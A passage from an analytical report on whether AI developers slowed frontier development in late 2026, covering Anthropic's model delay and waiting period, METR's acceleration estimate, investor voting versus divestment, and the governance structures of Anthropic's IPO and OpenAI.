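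The waiting period is the most original idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would stop AI-driven research from continually speeding itself up. Anthropic already applies a voluntary 14-day wait to new models that advance the frontier, though the models may do safety work during that time. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year if each one had to help build the next.

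| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly affects a developer that needs three months for each model. But if AI cut development time to five days, the wait would reduce the number of generations by almost three-quarters, and a 90-day wait would keep it below about four a year however fast development became. The real effect would be smaller, because a developer could keep using its older models during the wait and could try to make each generation a bigger improvement. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as a new model.

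Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still opposes a ban or a pause.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it became better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was a setback that Anthropic accepted without an immediate emergency or a promise that its rivals would do the same. The delay is the best evidence that at least one developer meant what it said in September.

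### Whether development slowed

Developers kept releasing models through the autumn, but the releases are weak evidence about whether developers have slowed down since September, because training for many of these models had probably begun before then. METR published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced that it was holding back new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models during the autumn, the last on 18 November.

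METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is more direct evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic's most careful critics could not fully check this, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up.

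At twice the earlier pace, a year of work produces as much progress as 104 weeks used to. If the six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted, the year would still produce as much as 92 weeks used to, or 77% more than a year at the old pace. Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one during the delay.

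METR's estimate covers October, so it cannot show the effect of a delay that began in November. It does show that Anthropic had not yet slowed down after publicly endorsing a slower pace. Google, which has more computing power than most of its rivals, did not announce a comparable delay at the time. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, but Amodei says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

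## Investors, shareholder votes and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic announced the delay to its next model on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Members of the public could now own its shares, and could lose money when it delayed a model. Investors, like customers and staff, can press a company by leaving or by speaking up, and economists have worked out when each should succeed. At Anthropic, though, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders.

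### Voting and selling

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a delay that would cut its value by $10 billion but spare the public an expected $50 billion of harm. An investor with $100,000 of its shares would lose $1,000. Everyone else would gain about $40 billion on balance, which is the public's $50 billion minus the other shareholders' $10 billion. If she gives other people's gains and losses a millionth of the weight she gives her own, she values that gain at $40,000, so she votes for the delay. Her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and in that case it decides the outcome, so she can vote as if the choice were hers alone.

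If she sells her shares instead, someone who doesn't care about the harm buys them at almost the same price, and the developer carries on. Share sales will persuade the developer to wait only if they lower its value by more than the $10 billion that waiting would cost it.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) proves a general version of this. Voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares and boycotting products achieve it only if everybody is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, they will vote down the delay. Selling and boycotting are then more effective than voting, though neither approach generally achieves the best outcome.

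The example depends on the investor's stake being small. A founder with 10% of the same developer would lose $1 billion, and would vote for the delay only if he gave other people at least 2.4% of the weight he gave himself, nearly a million times what the small investor needs to give them. Shareholders also have to believe the delay would prevent enough harm. One who thinks it would prevent only $5 billion of damage will vote against it, however much she cares about other people, because it would cost other shareholders more than that.

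If competitors picked up $6 billion of the $10 billion that the developer lost by delaying, an investor with the same percentage stake in every developer would lose only $400. But the competitors might also build the dangerous model themselves, so the delay would prevent less harm. An investor who owns shares across the industry would therefore do best by voting for a delay at every developer at once. Index funds own much of the industry, which in principle gives them a reason to solve the developers' collective action problem, but a coordinated campaign to delay products could raise antitrust problems too.

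### How little divestment costs a company

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), by the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimates that divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding it, by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. The shares they avoid also rise and fall closely with the shares they keep, so other investors need very little inducement to buy the avoided shares.

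Using an industry group's much higher count of socially conscious investors raises the estimate to 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. The researchers think even that is too small to affect what companies invest in.

That may be slightly too strong. Suppose investors in the trillion-dollar developer demand a return five percentage points above the growth rate of its profits. If the return they demand rose by 0.44 basis points, the developer's value would fall by about $900 million, far less than the $10 billion cost of the delay. If it rose by 8 basis points, the value would fall by about $16 billion, which is more than the delay would cost. Divestment could work for cheap safety measures if many more investors took part, but they would have to agree on which developers were careless and be willing to buy the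 shares back once a developer reformed.

A company that raises money privately may depend more on individual backers. Anthropic arranged a $26 billion private placement with business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Any of them would be harder to replace than a pension fund that sells its shares on the exchange. But these partners supply chips or computing power and gain when AI developers grow quickly, so they are unlikely to withdraw because one is growing too fast.

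### When founders hold the votes

Shareholders in listed American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though most of these votes are advisory. In 2024, shareholders asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk of their generative AI spreading misinformation. They also asked Microsoft to report on how it obtained data to train AI, and Amazon to create a board committee on AI. All these proposals failed, although none asked for a delay or anything else that would have put the company far behind its rivals.

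Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. A proposal at Alphabet or Meta can therefore get a low percentage of the vote even if many other shareholders support it. If founders with a fraction *F* of the votes all oppose a proposal, its support among everyone else is its overall percentage divided by 1 − *F*. The table shows the results for three levels of founder control, assuming that everyone votes.

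| Total vote in favour | Founders have no extra votes and little stock | Founders hold 50.1% | Founders hold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of other votes | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 75% |

In the last column, a proposal backed by half the outside votes would appear to have lost by four to one. Managers can see the adjusted figure too, but they do not have to act on it.

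Founders who ignore shareholders may regret it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its meetings. The activists had pointed to an expensive problem well in advance. Hirschman valued voice partly because it gives a company this kind of information, but a founder with enough votes can ignore it.

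### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, on 26 October. According to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, it then sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock. The company has five classes of share, described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the public bought only one of them.

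| Class | Held by | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |

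General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the Trust does not choose. The founders decide how to use the Class F share by majority vote, with one vote each, so four of them can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Issuing more Class A shares would not dilute the founders' control.

The founders own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each had about $20 billion of stock at the offer price, and together they owned roughly 9% of the company. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces the personal loss to about $40 million. The pledge probably makes it easier for them to accept a delay, but it also means a rising share price gives them more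 to spend on causes they care about.

Anthropic's structure makes it hard for impatient investors to force the company to hurry, and it prevents worried investors from forcing it to slow down. Broccardo and colleagues' hopeful result about voting requires a majority of shareholders to be slightly responsible, but at Anthropic the outcome depends on a majority of the founders.

As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary company might fear a lawsuit if they gave up profit to benefit outsiders. Public benefit status gives directors some protection, but it does not set how much profit they should give up. Shareholders with large enough stakes can sue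 over the balance, but the public cannot.

### What the Trust can and cannot do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei or stop a model's release themselves. To do either, they would have to appoint directors who agreed with them and replace any who changed their minds.

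The Trust's designers also limited its power by letting a large enough majority of shareholders overrule it, and they made the required majority grow over time as the technology became more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They called the arrangement a modest experiment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust together. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most personal gain have the most say.

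Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so a founder takes part in the board's oversight of her own management.

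A trustee who tried to impose a long delay would also have to consider how staff would react. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him after employees threatened to leave while a share sale was pending. A delay that cut Anthropic's shares to 10% below the offer price would cost its average employee more than $4 million. Many might accept the loss, given why they joined. If they did not, the Trust might be as unable to enforce its decision as OpenAI's board was.

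According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share and the employees' shares disappear. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so outside investors would need longer to change the board. The Trust would matter much more after the transition, but the most dangerous decisions about AI may well come earlier.

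### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors that, because of its structure, it might make choices that cost them money, even in the long run, and that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the filing's risk section, which runs to about 94 pages, Anthropic admits that the damage from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure.

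Mowshowitz is less impressed, and thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound as much like a normal company as possible. As he reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. It also said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had cited in September as a reason for pacing.

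Anthropic also said in the filings, on 2 November, that it might be about to reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September. The average engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic conceded that its measurements lag, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

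In an amendment dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its February promises about highly capable models are now probably close to applying, but they depend on what competitors do, so reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

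Anthropic also told investors that it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge. This is a useful public statement of where the company thinks it should stop, although the word "meaningful" is open to broad interpretation.

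### Why OpenAI stayed private

Altman told Fortune on 12 September that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work safety and alignment would require, and because the industry and governments had to find a way to work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In the same interview he said a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

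The safety explanation is plausible, since a company that expects to pause its training might prefer not to explain each pause to stock market investors. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models eight days later. But it had other reasons to wait. When it filed a confidential prospectus in June, it said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, and that it would be public in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) adds that OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion privately in September to pay for expansion. A company that can raise such sums without listing still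 faces pressure from investors, but from fewer of them and in private.

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors, and its safety committee could halt a release. The Foundation also received about 26% of the shares, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. The shares give the Foundation money for its charitable work, but they also give it a reason to want the share price to rise, even though it may have to order a costly delay.

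### Speed, disclosure and liability

Anthropic's spending commitments are one reason to expect public markets to press it for speed. By 10 November it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, about $67 billion a year at that rate, so it has to keep growing to cover those payments. Investors also have high expectations. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news.

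However, the listing also made it easier for Anthropic to wait. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and expected around $85 billion more from the offering and private placement. Together, these would cover about three years of commitments at the first year's rate. If a six-week delay reduced one quarter's revenue by 10%, it would cost $1.7 billion, less than 1% of that money. The founders' votes protect them from a shareholder revolt, so pressure for speed is more likely to come from recruits and staff who are paid in shares, and from the need to raise more capital later.

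Disclosure should have the opposite effect, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Anthropic's statements about its threshold are therefore more credible there than in a blog post. Regulators can also press for more detail before a listing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes a table of contractual obligations that Anthropic left blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing, then filled in a week later, but it cautions that not every such change comes from the regulator. Investors, however, care mainly about their own potential losses, so a company can satisfy them by describing a danger in detail without reducing it. The description may even protect the company, since investors cannot easily claim later that it hid the risk.

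Anthropic still kept some of the most important facts secret. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, acknowledged that its redactions made METR's report harder to check, but defended them partly because the details were commercially sensitive. Shareholders deciding whether Anthropic was moving too fast had to rely on METR's summary.

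Liability becomes a stronger incentive as a company gets richer. An accident that did $50 billion of damage would have bankrupted Anthropic a few years ago. The company could now pay for one, so its shareholders have more reason to want such accidents prevented. The incentive weakens for much larger disasters. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who sees a 10% chance of this has no financial reason to discount the shares relative to other investments, because all of them would be worthless afterwards.

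The first market evidence is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's shares closed their first day up 17%, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below the offer price within a week, before Anthropic announced the delay. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Investors evidently did not treat the announcement as a disaster, and Anthropic had gone further alone than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggested it would. But the shares were volatile throughout, and investors may have been reacting to other news or expecting a short delay. A six-month delay while a rival had the better model would be a much harder test.
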